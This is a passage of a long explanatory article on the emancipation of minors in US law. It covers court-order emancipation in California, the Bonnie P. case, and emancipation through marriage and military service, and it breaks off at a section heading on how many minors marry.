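# Emancipation of Minors: Leaving Legal Minority All at Once or One Power at a Time

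## What legal minority is and what emancipation ends

Emancipation ends a person's legal minority, in whole or in part, before they reach the age of majority. Minority is the legal status of everyone below that age, which is 18 in most places. Justia's *Emancipation Laws*, a survey of the fifty US states, gives 19 for Alabama and Nebraska and 21 for Mississippi, although Mississippi lets people make contracts about property at 18. An emancipated minor takes on some or all of an adult's legal standing. The parents lose some or all of their authority and usually the duty to pay for the minor's needs.

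Minors are legal persons. A baby can own a house, inherit money and have a claim against a careless driver, but cannot sell the house or hire a lawyer to pursue the claim. Lawyers call these limits on what a minor can do, or can do with binding effect, the disabilities of minority.

### The rules that make up minority

Much of the rest depends on contract. In most US states a minor's contract is voidable, so the minor may enforce it or back out, but the adult has no such choice. In Illinois, according to *Legal Ages*, an older state-by-state table, a contract still to be performed binds the minor only if he or she ratifies it after turning 18. A contract already performed stands unless the minor repudiates it within a reasonable time after that birthday. Contracts for necessities are an exception. The right to back out protects minors from bad bargains, but it also gives landlords and lenders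 a good reason to turn away a sixteen-year-old.

A minor generally needs an adult to bring a legal claim for them, either a guardian or a "next friend" who acts for the minor in that one case. Medical treatment generally needs a parent's consent, with exceptions that differ from state to state. The same table shows that Idaho lets minors consent from 14 to treatment for infectious diseases, and that Illinois lets minors consent if they are married, are parents or are victims of sexual assault. On where minors may live, the US Supreme Court described the common-law position in a 1995 case about drug tests for school athletes. The Court wrote that unemancipated minors lack even "the right to come and go at will", in the opinion excerpted in the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Vernonia School District v. Acton*.

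Legal minority also gives parents rights and duties. They decide where the child lives and, at common law, may claim what the child earns. In return, they must support the child. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, outlines a restatement on children in *Children and the Law* (The ALI Adviser). It lists parents' duties as economic support, education, medical care, and protection from harm by other people. American common law does not make parents liable for damage their child does simply because they are parents, but many states have statutes that do so in particular cases.

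A state can loosen one of these rules without changing the others. Minors in North Dakota can make most contracts as adults can, though not contracts about land, under provisions that go back to an 1877 law of the Dakota Territory. A sixteen-year-old there can sign her own employment contract but still has to live where her parents decide. *Parent and Child* (2021), a note in the *North Dakota Law Review* that argues for a court procedure in the state, treats this power to contract as a partial remedy.

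### What full emancipation changes

California and Connecticut each list the effects of emancipation. California's list, in Public.Law's *Family Code section 7050*, covers support, parental control and seventeen legal capacities, including making a will or creating a trust. Connecticut's list, in FindLaw's *Connecticut General Statutes Title 46B. Family Law § 46b-150d. Effect of emancipation*, has seventeen entries. The table combines the main effects from both lists.

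| Matter | The minor | The parents |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Loses the right to it | No longer owe it |
| Earnings | Keeps them | Lose their claim to them |
| Home and daily life | Chooses where to live | Lose control of the minor |
| Medical care | Consents alone | Need not agree, know or pay |
| Contracts and property | Makes binding contracts, buys and sells | Have no say |
| Lawsuits | Sues and answers claims in his or her own name | No longer act for the minor |
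| School | Enrols without parental consent | In Connecticut, no longer answer for attendance |
| Harm the minor causes | Remains answerable for it | Lose most liability that rested on parenthood |

Emancipated minors give up their claim to the state's protection as children, along with their claim on their parents. In Connecticut, nobody can petition to have an emancipated minor treated as abused, neglected or uncared for, and California counts emancipated minors as adults under its child-protection law.

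"Full" emancipation covers every purpose in the emancipation law, but some age limits fall outside that law. Recording Law's consumer guide *Emancipation of a Minor by State* (2026) lists the main federal ones: an emancipated sixteen-year-old still cannot vote or buy alcohol, and child-labour limits still depend on the worker's actual age.

Legislatures also revise the lists. When the Connecticut General Assembly raised the state's marriage age through *An Act Concerning the Legal Age to Marry in This State* (2017), an emancipated minor still counted as over 18 for both marriage and driving licences. By 2025, the list still included driving licences but no longer included marriage licences.

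### Origins in Rome and the common law

The word "emancipation" comes from Roman law, where it had little to do with youth. A Roman father held power over his children (*patria potestas*) until he died, whatever their age, and what a son earned or inherited went in principle to the father. *Emancipatio* released a child from this power. Under the Twelve Tables, the code of the fifth century BC, a father who sold his son three times lost his power over him. Later lawyers turned this rule into a ceremony in which the father sold his son to a friend, the friend freed him, and they repeated the sale until the third one ended the father's power. For a daughter, one sale was enough. A man of forty might need *emancipatio*, and a boy of ten who received it came under a guardian's authority instead of his father's.

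Roman law dealt with inexperience separately. Magistrates could undo a disadvantageous bargain made by someone under 25, and a young person with property often had a curator to approve transactions. Under the later empire, the emperor could grant *venia aetatis* ("indulgence of age"), which let a man of 20 or a woman of 18 manage property as if they were of full age, though they still needed a court's permission to sell or mortgage land.

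English and American common law also kept the two matters apart. The typical question there was who owned a working child's wages, and a father emancipated the child by giving up his claim to them. According to *Effect Of Emancipation*, a section of Page's treatise on contracts, the child owned what he earned from then on, but could not recover pay for earlier work and gained no wider power to contract. Another old treatise, excerpted in Chest of Books' *Emancipation Of An Infant*, applied the same limit to minors who married. It added that public policy barred a parent from escaping the duty of support by emancipating the child.

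Two cases that *Parent and Child* cites fit this narrow conception. In *Porter v. Powell* (1890), the Iowa court held that a child could keep her own wages and still call on her parent to pay her medical expenses. A North Carolina court reasoned similarly in 1912 about a son who kept his wages and then fell ill. Over time, judges went further and declared children emancipated to end parental support, both for those who earned their own living and for defiant ones who had run away. According to *Parent and Child*, legislatures acted partly because other courts were too reluctant to find emancipation even where it would have helped the child. In the early 1970s, only about eight states had emancipation statutes.

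These statutes changed the meaning of "emancipation". The treatise in Chest of Books said that a decree removing a minor's legal disabilities went "beyond mere emancipation". The Utah Legislature now defines emancipation as a legal status, created by court order, that lets a minor live independently of parents and exercise the adult rights listed in the statute.

### The routes in use today

Most US states recognise some or all of four routes.

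- **Court order.** A judge emancipates a minor after a petition, usually on proof that the minor can live independently and that the order serves the minor's best interests, meaning his or her welfare as the court sees it.
- **Marriage.** A valid marriage emancipates a minor in many states, though Vermont General Assembly's *Emancipation of Minors* counts only marriages made before July 1, 2023, and California's governor signed a ban on marriage under 18 on September 30, 2026, as La and Lathan (2026), in *California bans child marriage after 9-year fight to outlaw the practice*, reported.
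- **Military service.** Active duty has the same effect in many states, in practice from 17, the lowest age at which the armed forces accept recruits, and then only with a parent's consent.
- **Agreement or conduct.** Parent and child may agree on emancipation, or a court may infer it from what they did, for instance when a parent has given up control and the child is self-supporting.

The routes can overlap. Public.Law's *Family Code section 7002* lists the first three for California, where any one of them is enough. In Connecticut, according to Justia's *Section 46b-150b* (2023), marriage and active duty are grounds on which a judge may order emancipation, as are living apart while controlling one's own finances and, more generally, good cause.

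By a count from Justia's survey, 34 states have a statutory procedure for emancipation by a court, and 16 states and the District of Columbia have none. Twenty-five of the 34 set the minimum age at 16. California accepts petitions from 14, Arkansas and Wyoming from 17, and Alabama from 18, a year before its own age of majority. Indiana, Kansas, Mississippi, Oklahoma and Tennessee specify no minimum. Utah's current statute confirms Justia's minimum age of 16 for that state, and the Social Security Administration's *State Emancipation Law Survey Results*, an official survey from about 2019, cites the same ages as Justia from the codes of California, Arkansas and Wyoming. Recording Law's May 2026 page lists the same 16 states without a statute. It gives a minimum age of 16 in four of the states where Justia finds no minimum, but its ages deserve less weight because it is a secondary guide.

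Other counts differ, mostly because their compilers classified the same laws differently. *Parent and Child* counted 31 states in 2021. Its list includes Colorado, Massachusetts and Rhode Island, which Justia places among the states without a procedure, and omits Alaska, Florida, Hawaii, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Tennessee. Hawaii's procedure dates only from 2024. Sources also disagree about what Colorado law allows. The Social Security Administration reads a definition in the state's children's code as allowing petitions from age 15, whereas Justia relies on the Colorado courts' explanation that no such action exists. The courts are probably the better guide, since they would have to hear the petition.

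The figure of 34 also overstates how many states let minors ask a court for adult status. In Florida a guardian has to file, and in Alabama a minor can file only in the absence of a parent. Arkansas and Indiana reserve full emancipation for young people whose cases are already before a juvenile court. Oklahoma's procedure covers only contracts and business. Montana and New Hampshire grant limited emancipation, which covers only the rights listed in the court order.

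In states without an emancipation statute, the question tends to come up in another dispute. New York courts do not issue emancipation orders, but a judge deciding a child-support case may find that the child has become emancipated, and that finding applies only to that case. Court procedures for emancipation are less common in other common-law countries. England and Wales have none, and instead let minors exercise particular powers at set ages or when they are competent to do so. In Canada, only Quebec lets a minor petition a court directly for emancipation.

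### Majority, and leaving foster care

Reaching majority has many of the same effects as emancipation, but nobody has to prove that he or she can pay rent. The Connecticut Attorney General, in an *Attorney General's Opinion* on an applicant under 18, explained that guardianship and the duty of support end at 18, and that before then a child has a right to support unless emancipated. A court cannot return an adult to minority for running out of money, but several states allow a minor's emancipation to be reversed. A Nevada court may void an emancipation if the minor becomes indigent, and in New York a minor who moves back home may no longer count as emancipated.

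Child-welfare agencies also use "emancipation" to mean aging out of foster care, which happens at 18 or, where the state extends care, as late as 21. The young person is normally already an adult. Aging out ends a placement and the help that came with it, and it doesn't require a judge to find that the person is ready to manage without them. Some states exclude foster children from the court procedure for emancipating minors. Iowa excludes minors in the care or custody of the state, and Vermont excludes those in the custody of its commissioner for children and families.

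A full emancipation order for a sixteen-year-old therefore ends the parents' control, removes the legal disabilities of age, and cancels the duty of support all at once. Older law did these things separately or refused to do them at all. One practical reason to keep them together is that a minor who has to live alone needs to sign a lease, keep her wages and see a doctor, and the people she deals with need to know what she can legally do. But a minor may be ready to consent to treatment long before he is ready to borrow money, and may need his parents' support throughout. The disagreement is over whether minority should end as one status or power by power.

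## The case for a single change of status by court order

California's Emancipation of Minors Law, passed in 1978, lets a judge end minority with one declaration, which changes the minor's legal position towards parents, landlords, employers and doctors on the same day. Its purpose, under *Family Code section 7001*, is to give "a clear statement" of what emancipation is and its consequences, and to let minors obtain a court declaration of their status. Older case law still covers minors who become emancipated without a declaration, but they have no court document to show anyone.

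### From petition to declaration

Only the minor may file the petition. *Family Code section 7120* requires it to state specific facts about the minor's age, living arrangements, management of money and source of income.

The minor must be at least 14 and must be willingly living apart from parents or guardian, with their "consent or acquiescence". The Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, explains to minors in its *Emancipation Pamphlet* (2018) that this means the parents "do not object to you living apart from them", so silence can be enough. The consent applies to the living arrangement, not the petition. Under the code's wording, a father who has let his daughter move in with her aunt may have acquiesced even if he opposes her emancipation.

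The minor must be managing his or her own financial affairs, and none of the income may come from activity that is a crime under state or federal law. The minor has to attach a declaration of income and expenses as evidence, and the Judicial Council suggests adding letters from an employer and a landlord. A minor who cannot afford the filing fee may ask the court to waive it, and inability to pay is not by itself evidence about the minor's financial responsibility.

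*Family Code section 7121* then requires reasonable notice to parents, guardians and anyone else entitled to custody before the judge hears the case, unless nobody can find them or the minor shows that notice is impossible for another reason. A minor who knows where a parent lives but doesn't want that parent to know about the petition must give the court every reason and ask it to waive notice. The clerk also notifies the local child support agency and, if the minor is already under the juvenile court, the probation or welfare department. Parents get a form they can sign to consent. The California Courts notice of hearing includes a warning that a court may later rescind the declaration and that parents may then owe support and medical coverage.

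The judge has 30 days from filing to grant the petition, deny it or set a hearing, which must take place within another 30 days. If the parents have received or waived notice and the consents are in order, the judge may grant the petition without a hearing. This procedure fits the legislature's wish, stated in the code's *Section 7110-7111* (2009), for proceedings "as simple and inexpensive as possible", with forms that minors can use without a lawyer.

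The last check is the minor's best interests. Under Family Code section 7122, the court must grant the petition if the minor fits the description in section 7120 and emancipation "would not be contrary to the minor's best interest", so a petitioner doesn't have to prove that emancipation is the best thing for her. The Judicial Council's pamphlet paraphrases this as "it is good for you", which is a stricter test than the code's. If the judge refuses, the minor can ask a higher court to review the decision, according to a summary in the California Globe, a state news site.

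A successful petitioner receives a declaration, which is conclusive evidence of emancipation under section 7122. The California Courts form, *Declaration of Emancipation of Minor After Hearing*, declares the petitioner emancipated "for the purposes set forth" in the Family Code, which are listed in section 7050. Under Public.Law's text of that section, parents remain liable for harm the minor causes where the state's Vehicle Code makes them liable. The declaration does not give the minor any new welfare benefits.

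The criteria leave judges a good deal of discretion. Chan (1979), in *Emancipation of Minors Act*, a law review article published soon after the law passed, called the law a valuable tool for minors who can handle adult responsibilities but complained that it gave courts too little guidance on evidence. Chan wanted courts to read the criteria generously. A minor should count as "managing" her finances if she can obtain basic necessities and decides how to spend her own money, whatever its source. She should count as living "separate and apart" even in the family home if she makes her own decisions, and her parents should count as acquiescing if they have let her make them. Chan would also have dropped the best-interests test as an unnecessary and highly subjective intrusion on the minor's autonomy, since a minor can meet every other requirement and still lose on it.

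### *Bonnie P. v. Superior Court*

In *Bonnie P. v. Superior Court* (2005), the California Court of Appeal took a much stricter view. Jacqueline P., aged 16, gave birth to a daughter on April 30, 2005, left her mother's home and moved in with her boyfriend and his parents. She petitioned for emancipation on May 19, stating that she was living apart without her parents' consent and managed her own finances. The attached declaration undercut her claim about finances. Her only listed job was about three weeks at a grocery store the summer before, and she reported that other people paid all of her $2,070 in monthly expenses.

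By the hearing on June 16, she had full-time summer work at a package delivery firm for $6.75 an hour. A forty-hour week would earn her about $1,170 a month before tax, a little over half of her stated expenses, and she planned to go part-time when school resumed. Her boyfriend's family supplied food, utilities and childcare. She said that if they could no longer help, she could use a guest house belonging to a friend's mother. Officers had just arrested the boyfriend outside the courtroom on outstanding felony warrants, and the judge expressed concern that his parents' immigration status might put the household at risk.

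Jacqueline's father, who attended by telephone, opposed the petition. He thought she lacked the maturity to live on her own and offered her a home, counselling and help with childcare. He also told the court that her mother had reported her missing. Jacqueline answered that he had an anger problem and could not afford to support her and the baby on about $800 a month in disability payments. The trial judge granted the petition anyway. Jacqueline had a child and was doing well at school, with a 3.5 grade average, and in the judge's view neither parent could provide for her properly.

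Both parents challenged the declaration, and the Court of Appeal ordered the trial judge to cancel it. Presiding Justice McConnell, writing for three judges, first found the procedure defective because nobody had sworn in the witnesses or the interpreter, and the father could not hear who was speaking. McConnell reasoned that courts could not skip the ordinary rules of evidence just because the legislature wanted simple proceedings, since a contested emancipation affects a parent's constitutional right to direct a child's upbringing.

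The petition would have failed even if every statement had been under oath. The lack of evidence that either parent had accepted the move was enough to decide the case. Jacqueline's lawyers argued that her parents had acquiesced by failing to provide for her. McConnell rejected this argument because parental neglect may justify a child-protection case in juvenile court but is not a ground for emancipation under section 7120. Jacqueline also was not managing her own finances. She had been away from home for six weeks, her full-time job was temporary, and her "speculative fall-back plan" gave "little assurance" that she could pay rent, look after the baby and stay in school without her boyfriend's family.

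It is unclear whether Chan's reading would have saved the petition. Jacqueline was making her own decisions about money, and the source of the money did not matter under Chan's reading. But someone whose food and housing depend entirely on another family's goodwill is not obviously "able to obtain basic necessities". Her parents had also not agreed to let her run her own life.

### Why change everything at once

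The best argument for a single status is that other people can rely on it. A landlord who rents to an unemancipated sixteen-year-old risks having her back out of the lease. If she dies before majority or within a reasonable time after it, her heirs may also back out, according to *Disaffirmance Of Contracts* (2007), an earlier edition of the relevant California sections. A declaration of emancipation removes that risk, and the Judicial Council tells minors to keep copies for employers, landlords, doctors and school officials.

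The legislature also protected people who deal with the minor. If the minor applies, the Department of Motor Vehicles records the emancipation and prints it on the minor's identification card (California Family Code section 7140). Anyone who examines the card in good faith and relies on the minor's word has the same rights as if the minor were emancipated (section 7141). If a court cancels the declaration, the card becomes invalid (section 7143), but contracts already made stay in force (section 7135, 2011), so a landlord who has checked a card doesn't have to follow the tenant's later history in court. *Voiding or Rescinding a Declaration of Minor Emancipation* (Micheli, 2026) describes the rule on existing contracts as still current.

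Public agencies need the same certainty. The Social Security Administration's survey lists a court order as the proof of emancipation in Alaska. Under the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Procedures for Handling Emancipated Minors*, deputies are to try to verify a young person's claim to be emancipated, using the motor vehicle database if necessary. If they cannot verify it, and the young person appears to need protection or to have committed an offence that applies only to minors, they are to proceed as they would with any other minor.

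Strictly, this is an argument for a clear public record, since a card listing two or three powers would also show a landlord what the minor could legally agree to. But a single status takes less work to read, and it saves each reader from having to decide whether a power to "contract for housing", for example, covers a loan for the deposit.

A different argument is that rights should come with matching duties. The Michigan Legislature's statute *Rights and responsibilities of emancipated minor; obligation and liability of parents* gives an emancipated minor "the rights and responsibilities of an adult", with some exceptions for age. *Minor Changes* (Sanger and Willemsen, 1992), a field study of emancipation in two California counties, describes the exchange: emancipated minors can sign contracts and stay out late, but their parents no longer have to support them.

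Some legal powers are more closely tied than others to the duties and losses that come with them. A person who can make a binding contract should have to pay what she owes under it, since otherwise nobody would deal with her and the power would be worth little. The loss of parental support doesn't follow from the power to contract in the same way. A sixteen-year-old could sign an enforceable lease while her parents still paid for her food. In *Diamond v. Diamond* (2012), the New Mexico Supreme Court allowed an emancipated minor to keep her right to support.

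Fairness to parents connects support with the rest of the change in status. In *Roe v. Doe* (1971), a New York father stopped paying his daughter's tuition and living expenses at a private university because she would not follow his decisions about where she lived and what she studied. New York's highest court upheld the dismissal of a support order against him because his decisions were "reasonable". *Standards Relating to Rights of Minors* (1980), a set of model rules from the Joint Commission on Juvenile Justice Standards of the Institute of Judicial Administration and the American Bar Association, cites the case. It recommends ending support for a minor who lives apart from the custodial parent and manages her own finances. It makes an exception for a child living elsewhere after a court has found that she was in danger, so that a dangerous parent cannot save money by driving a child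 out.

This argument is sound, but it doesn't require a change of status. The New York judges relied on the law of support alone, and the father owed nothing more even though no court had declared his daughter an adult. The commission opposed emancipation by judicial decree. It wanted legislatures to settle support, medical consent and contracts in separate rules, with a general test of emancipation only for disputes those rules did not cover. California's procedure relieves parents who have already let the child go, but it also gives limited help to the parent in *Roe v. Doe*. Only the minor can file, so a father cannot use it to end his obligations to a daughter who defies him.

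### What "all" leaves out

Section 7050 is a list of purposes, and powers it doesn't include, such as voting and buying alcohol, do not change. Michigan's statute instead gives the minor an adult's position in general, then excepts constitutional and statutory ages for voting and alcohol, along with other "health and safety regulations" that apply because of age. The two states' approaches have much the same effect. A state statute reproduced by PocketLaw, a legal reference site, also excepts tobacco and firearms, and keeps emancipated minors covered by the criminal laws that protect victims below a certain age.

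An emancipated minor must still attend school, although section 7050 lets her enrol herself. Los Angeles sheriff's deputies may detain her if they suspect her of truancy and return her to school officials. She can apply for a work permit without a parent's request, but California's child-labour laws otherwise still cover her, according to both CalChamber (the state chamber of commerce) and AICP's *Information on Minors and Employment* (a guide for film and commercial producers). The permit and the limits on a minor's hours both matter a good deal to someone who has to pay her own rent.

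Emancipation also changes only part of a minor's position under criminal law. In California, it removes her from the juvenile court's powers over conduct that is an offence only for the young. If she is suspected of an actual crime, deputies handle her like any other minor, except that they can release her without a parent present. The Judicial Council warned in 2018 that emancipated minors still needed parental consent to marry, and the state's new ban on marriage under 18 is stricter.

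Legislatures seldom explain these exceptions, but Michigan's phrase about health and safety suggests the likely reason. Emancipation mainly affects a minor's private dealings with parents and with people who might hire her, treat her or sell to her. The limits that remain are mostly public rules that parents could never have waived. A mother cannot permit her son to vote at 16 or excuse him from school for good, so ending her authority does not entitle him to vote or leave school. Similarly, emancipation removes the parent's role in a work permit but not the state's.

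Treating a sixteen-year-old as an adult of 18 would not let her buy alcohol, because the drinking age is 21, as Recording Law notes. Recording Law traces the voting age to the Twenty-sixth Amendment, but that amendment guarantees the vote from 18 and does not forbid a lower age. A state could therefore add voting to its list for emancipated minors. Neither California nor Michigan has, presumably because a judge's finding that a minor can pay her rent has little to do with whether she should vote.

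"All at once" means all the powers on one legislature's list. That weakens any claim that adulthood is indivisible, since California divides it in the statute meant to confer it. It weakens the practical case for a single change of status less, since a minor who lives alone can manage without being able to vote.

### Proving independence while still a minor

In *The Emancipation Paradox*, written for the National Youth Rights Association, a group that campaigns against age restrictions, Zane Miller (2026) argues that minors seeking emancipation must prove an independence that minority prevents them from building. They need stable housing and money, but landlords avoid tenants whose contracts are voidable. Most banks want an adult on the account, and that adult can empty it. Miller reports that this happened to him and to a friend, Dani, whose mother took thousands of dollars of her earnings.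 Minors also need identity documents to open an account without a parent, get a job or get a driving licence, and the parent usually holds those documents.

A minor without a lease can move in with another adult, and Miller accepts that most states only require minors to live apart from their parents. But a parent who objects can report the child as a runaway. In Georgia, an adult who knowingly harbours a runaway and fails to tell the parents for 72 hours commits an offence. Iowa also penalises people who shelter runaways, and its emancipation statute generally requires minors to live independently for three months before emancipation. Minors with the most controlling parents are therefore the least likely to meet the conditions.

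Miller would have judges ask whether a minor is capable of independence instead of whether she has already achieved it. They would look at school performance, work ethic, knowledge of budgeting, and plans for housing and employment. Parental consent would never be necessary, and there might be no minimum age.

Supporters reply that requiring this proof protects minors who would fail on their own. A declaration ends the parents' duty of support, so a judge who overestimates a sixteen-year-old may leave her with rent to pay and nobody obliged to help. *Bonnie P.* is a fair test of Miller's recommendation, because the trial judge roughly followed it, granting the petition of a good student with a job and a sense of responsibility. The Court of Appeal looked at Jacqueline's budget. Full-time summer wages would not have covered her expenses, and she was about to cut her hours. If she had lost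 the help of her boyfriend's family after the declaration, her maturity would not have helped her pay for the baby's food. The Judicial Council lists less drastic choices for minors in difficulty, including mediation, help from public agencies, living with a relative and an informal agreement to live elsewhere, and none of them requires giving up support.

Miller concedes much of this. He writes that some minors will leave controlling homes without the experience to manage alone right away, and he wants states to provide mentors, housing coordinators and budgeting lessons, modeled on extended foster care. That is a reasonable answer, but it depends on services that a court cannot create by granting a petition. Until they exist, looser criteria would shift the risk of a mistaken judgment onto the minor. The legal obstacles Miller describes are real, but he does not show how common the problem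 is. He relies on his own experience and one friend's, and does not count the capable minors whom courts have turned away.

The reply justifies the financial test but not the requirement that the parents acquiesce, which decided *Bonnie P.* A minor could have a steady job, savings and a room at her aunt's house, and still lose because her father wants her back. The requirement protects his authority whether or not she can cope. McConnell's opinion required a proper hearing because of the parents' constitutional rights, but it took the need for acquiescence from the statute, so it did not decide whether California could drop that requirement. The commission's 1980 model rules did not include it. Their general test required a separate home, "whether or not with parental consent", and management of one's own finances. Under that test a capable minor with an obstructive parent could succeed,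 and Jacqueline would still have had to show that she could pay her way.

In California, a court can rescind a minor's emancipation if she becomes destitute. This makes a wrong decision less dangerous, though it doesn't undo all the harm. Her parents may have to support her again, but she is still bound by any lease or loan she signed while emancipated.

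## The case for tying adult status to marriage or military service

A valid marriage or active military duty ends minority in states that recognise these routes, and the minor does not have to show a judge a budget or a place to live. The traditional reason is that the minor has taken on obligations that a parent's authority would obstruct. For example, a mother cannot decide where her married daughter lives, or keep her son home when he has orders to join a ship.

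### Parents and a married child

Courts developed this reasoning largely in cases about young wives. In *Aldrich v. Bennett* (1885), a New Hampshire court held that a parent had no claim to a married daughter's work or wages, even if she had married against the parent's wishes. In the Minnesota case *State ex rel. Scott v. Lowell* (1899), a father claimed the right to keep his daughter from going to her husband. The court treated the marriage as valid until annulled, and reasoned that marriage "creates relations inconsistent with subjection to the control of the parent".

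This argument did not depend on the parents' permission. In a case about an alleged kidnapping, the Georgia Court of Appeals (1938) noted that a girl could validly marry against her parents' wishes, even if she got her licence only because an official had neglected his duty. In the court's view, the marriage itself ended parental control, because the child had taken on "inconsistent responsibilities".

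The same opinion cited a section of the Georgia code that made the husband head of the family and his wife subject to him. For a girl, marriage partly replaced her father's authority with her husband's. A court hardly needed to ask whether she was ready to run her own life, since she wasn't legally expected to. American law has since dropped the husband's authority, so the argument now has to rest on what spouses owe each other. It still has some force, because two people can't keep a home and raise a baby together if a parent can order one of them to leave.

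In a case about a young wife, the Louisiana Supreme Court (1946) extended the reasoning to a public duty, compulsory schooling. The court reasoned that a husband had to support his family however young he was, and that a pregnant wife could hardly attend school in the weeks around the birth. It concluded that marriage at any age was inconsistent with compulsory attendance. In California, by contrast, a minor emancipated by court declaration must still go to school.

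All these cases explain why the parents should lose control, but not why the minor should gain the power to sign a binding lease. According to the old treatise in Chest of Books, marriage did not confer that power. California's modern code frees a married minor from parental control and also lets the minor sign a binding lease.

### Enlistment

The military version of the argument is clearest in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Williams* (1937). Benson Williams joined the navy in January 1919, aged 17. His parents consented in writing and gave up their claim to his pay, on condition that he carry $10,000 of life insurance for his mother. He cancelled the policy the next year and died in the service in 1921. His mother sued the government for the insurance money. An appeals court agreed with her that the navy could not accept her son on that condition and then ignore it.

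The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Congress could require military service from minors with or without their parents' consent, and nothing in its laws let parents attach conditions. Justice Butler wrote that enlistment "effects a change of status". From then until his death, Williams was under the government's control in everything that affected his service, and he could cancel his own insurance. But Butler described a limited emancipation, "at least to the extent" that recruits must obey military rules and may spend their pay as they like, and he did not need to decide whether a seventeen-year-old sailor could also buy a house.

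Earlier courts had relied on the state's need for soldiers, which has little to do with a minor's maturity. In *Lanahan v. Birge* (1862), decided during the Civil War, a Connecticut court reasoned that a minor whom the state could draft must also be free to volunteer. The state's claim to his service took priority over his father's claim to his labour. In *In re Morrissey* (1890), the U.S. Supreme Court said that the age at which a minor can take on any duty, "military or civil", was wholly a matter for the legislature.

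At the time, Congress had declared minors over 16 capable of military service, and the navy law in *Williams* let boys join from 14 with a parent's consent. Section 505 of title 10 of the United States Code now sets the minimum age at 17 and requires consent for a recruit under 18 only if a parent or guardian is entitled to his custody and control. *Emancipation and Military Service*, Stateside Legal's guide for service members, explains that an emancipated seventeen-year-old can therefore enlist without permission when nobody has that right. California's code still mentions enlistment from 16 with the approval of a parent or court, but the armed forces follow the federal minimum.

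The parental consent rule for enlistment protects parents. According to *Morrissey*, a parent who never agreed may ask a court to return the child, but a recruit who regrets enlisting cannot use the missing consent to get out. An unemancipated seventeen-year-old therefore becomes emancipated by service only if a parent first consents. North Dakota imposes a similar condition on marriage. *Parent and Child* describes marriage with parental consent as the only route to emancipation there before 18.

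As a substitute for a test of readiness, military service has a practical advantage over marriage, because recruiters choose whom to accept and the armed forces then house, feed and pay them. USLegal's question-and-answer page *Is he still going to be considered emancipated* quotes a New York opinion that found a US Naval Academy student emancipated because the government largely controlled his life and supplied most of his material needs. Nobody checks that a seventeen-year-old wife's husband can support her, and if he leaves she may have to find a flat quickly, which a recruit of the same age living in barracks doesn't need to know how to do.

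Some states still do not treat military service as enough to emancipate a minor. The Social Security Administration's survey cites a 1961 Maryland case in which a dependent minor who had joined the military was not emancipated, and a 2010 Illinois decision that neither marriage nor enlistment emancipates automatically. In child support cases, Indiana leaves the question to a court order. North Dakota doesn't count service as grounds for emancipation. *Williams* nevertheless limits what a parent there can do, because federal control over a recruit's service overrides parental control whether or not the state considers him emancipated.

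### Divorce and discharge

In California, a minor who enters a valid marriage stays emancipated even after a divorce, but one who joins the armed forces is emancipated only while on active duty. A recruit discharged at 17 therefore becomes an unemancipated minor again unless he has another ground for emancipation.

Michigan, like California, emancipates minors "during the period" of active duty. Georgia's rule also depends on active duty. New York courts look at the facts of each case, and discharge removes both facts that mattered in the Naval Academy case, the government's control and its support. *In re Von Dieselskie* (1887) involved a youth under 21 who had enlisted a second time without his father's consent. The court held that he still owed his father obedience and that his father could still collect his wages, so his first enlistment had apparently not freed him permanently.

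Louisiana protects the married minor's status most strongly. A judge there may modify or end a court-ordered emancipation for good cause, but not emancipation by marriage, which continues even after the marriage ends. This is odd, because it gives more secure adult status to a minor who only had to marry than to one who had to persuade a judge.

Emancipation through military service ends at discharge, when the command and pay that justified it also end. Emancipation through marriage continues after divorce, even though the household that justified it is gone. This is probably because divorce can leave a seventeen-year-old with a baby, a lease and a claim against her former husband, and returning her to her parents' control would complicate all three. But her parents' duty to support her does not return either, so if her former husband pays nothing, she has the legal powers of an adult and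 no one is obliged to house her.

### Marriages that minors cannot leave

Stephanie Lowry's account of her marriage in Ohio shows how tying adult status to marriage can fail. She became pregnant at 15 by a 19-year-old man and married him at 16. In *Bill to ban child marriages in Ohio stuck in Columbus* (Henry, 2026), Lowry says her mother thought marriage was the best option and has since regretted it. In News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio Republicans stall ban on child marriage*, she says her mother forced her. The marriage became abusive, and at 17 she was homeless with a nine-month-old baby. She could not get housing or file for divorce until she turned 18.

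Lowry says marriage "technically emancipated" her. Her mother no longer had to house or support her, but she did not gain an adult's rights. This is one person's testimony, given in a campaign to change the law, but it fits the old rule that marriage did not expand a minor's power to make contracts. That rule may have seemed tolerable when the law expected a husband to provide for his wife, but it leaves a married minor with nowhere to go if her husband is dangerous.

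CHILD USA, which campaigns for children's legal protection, describes the same trap more generally in *Old Enough to Marry, Too Young to Leave*. A friend who takes in a married minor may risk a charge of harbouring a runaway, and lawyers have the same reason as landlords to turn the minor away. Some states do not treat married minors as emancipated at all, so they take on the burdens of marriage while their rights are still restricted. Age limits can also keep them out of domestic violence shelters.

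The objection is weaker in a state such as California, where a married minor can sign contracts and bring lawsuits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1267 (Pellerin)* (2026), an analysis of the bill that became the state's ban, includes the sponsor's argument that a minor one day short of 18 cannot easily leave home, enter a shelter or retain an attorney. This argument fits a girl trying to escape a wedding better than one who has already married. After the wedding, the code would allow her to do these things, though she might still have to convince a shelter or a lawyer that it does.

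The other half of the objection is that the minor may never have wanted to marry, and no rule about powers after the wedding addresses that. States that allow these marriages usually rely on a parent's or judge's approval in place of the minor's legal capacity to decide. But the parent may be the one pressuring the minor to marry. The committee cites a 2019 interview study by Wadi and colleagues of people who had married between 13 and 17, a majority of whom had been pressured by their families, in some cases with threats. Pregnancy increased the pressure. Such a study can show how families bring about an unwanted marriage, but not how often they do it.

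In 2018, California tried to deal with coercion in marriages involving minors. Court staff had to interview each partner and at least one parent of each minor separately, then report any sign of force, threats or fraud to a judge. The judge also met each partner in private, and if the judge approved the marriage, the couple had to wait 30 days for a licence. A seventeen-year-old with a high school diploma could skip the interviews and the wait, and a pregnant sixteen-year-old could skip the wait. The procedure didn't test whether the minor could manage a household, although marriage would make her an adult for most legal purposes.

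Supporters of a ban also pointed to California's law on unlawful sex with a minor, which does not apply to the minor's spouse. An adult could therefore marry someone with whom sex would otherwise be a crime.

### How many minors marry

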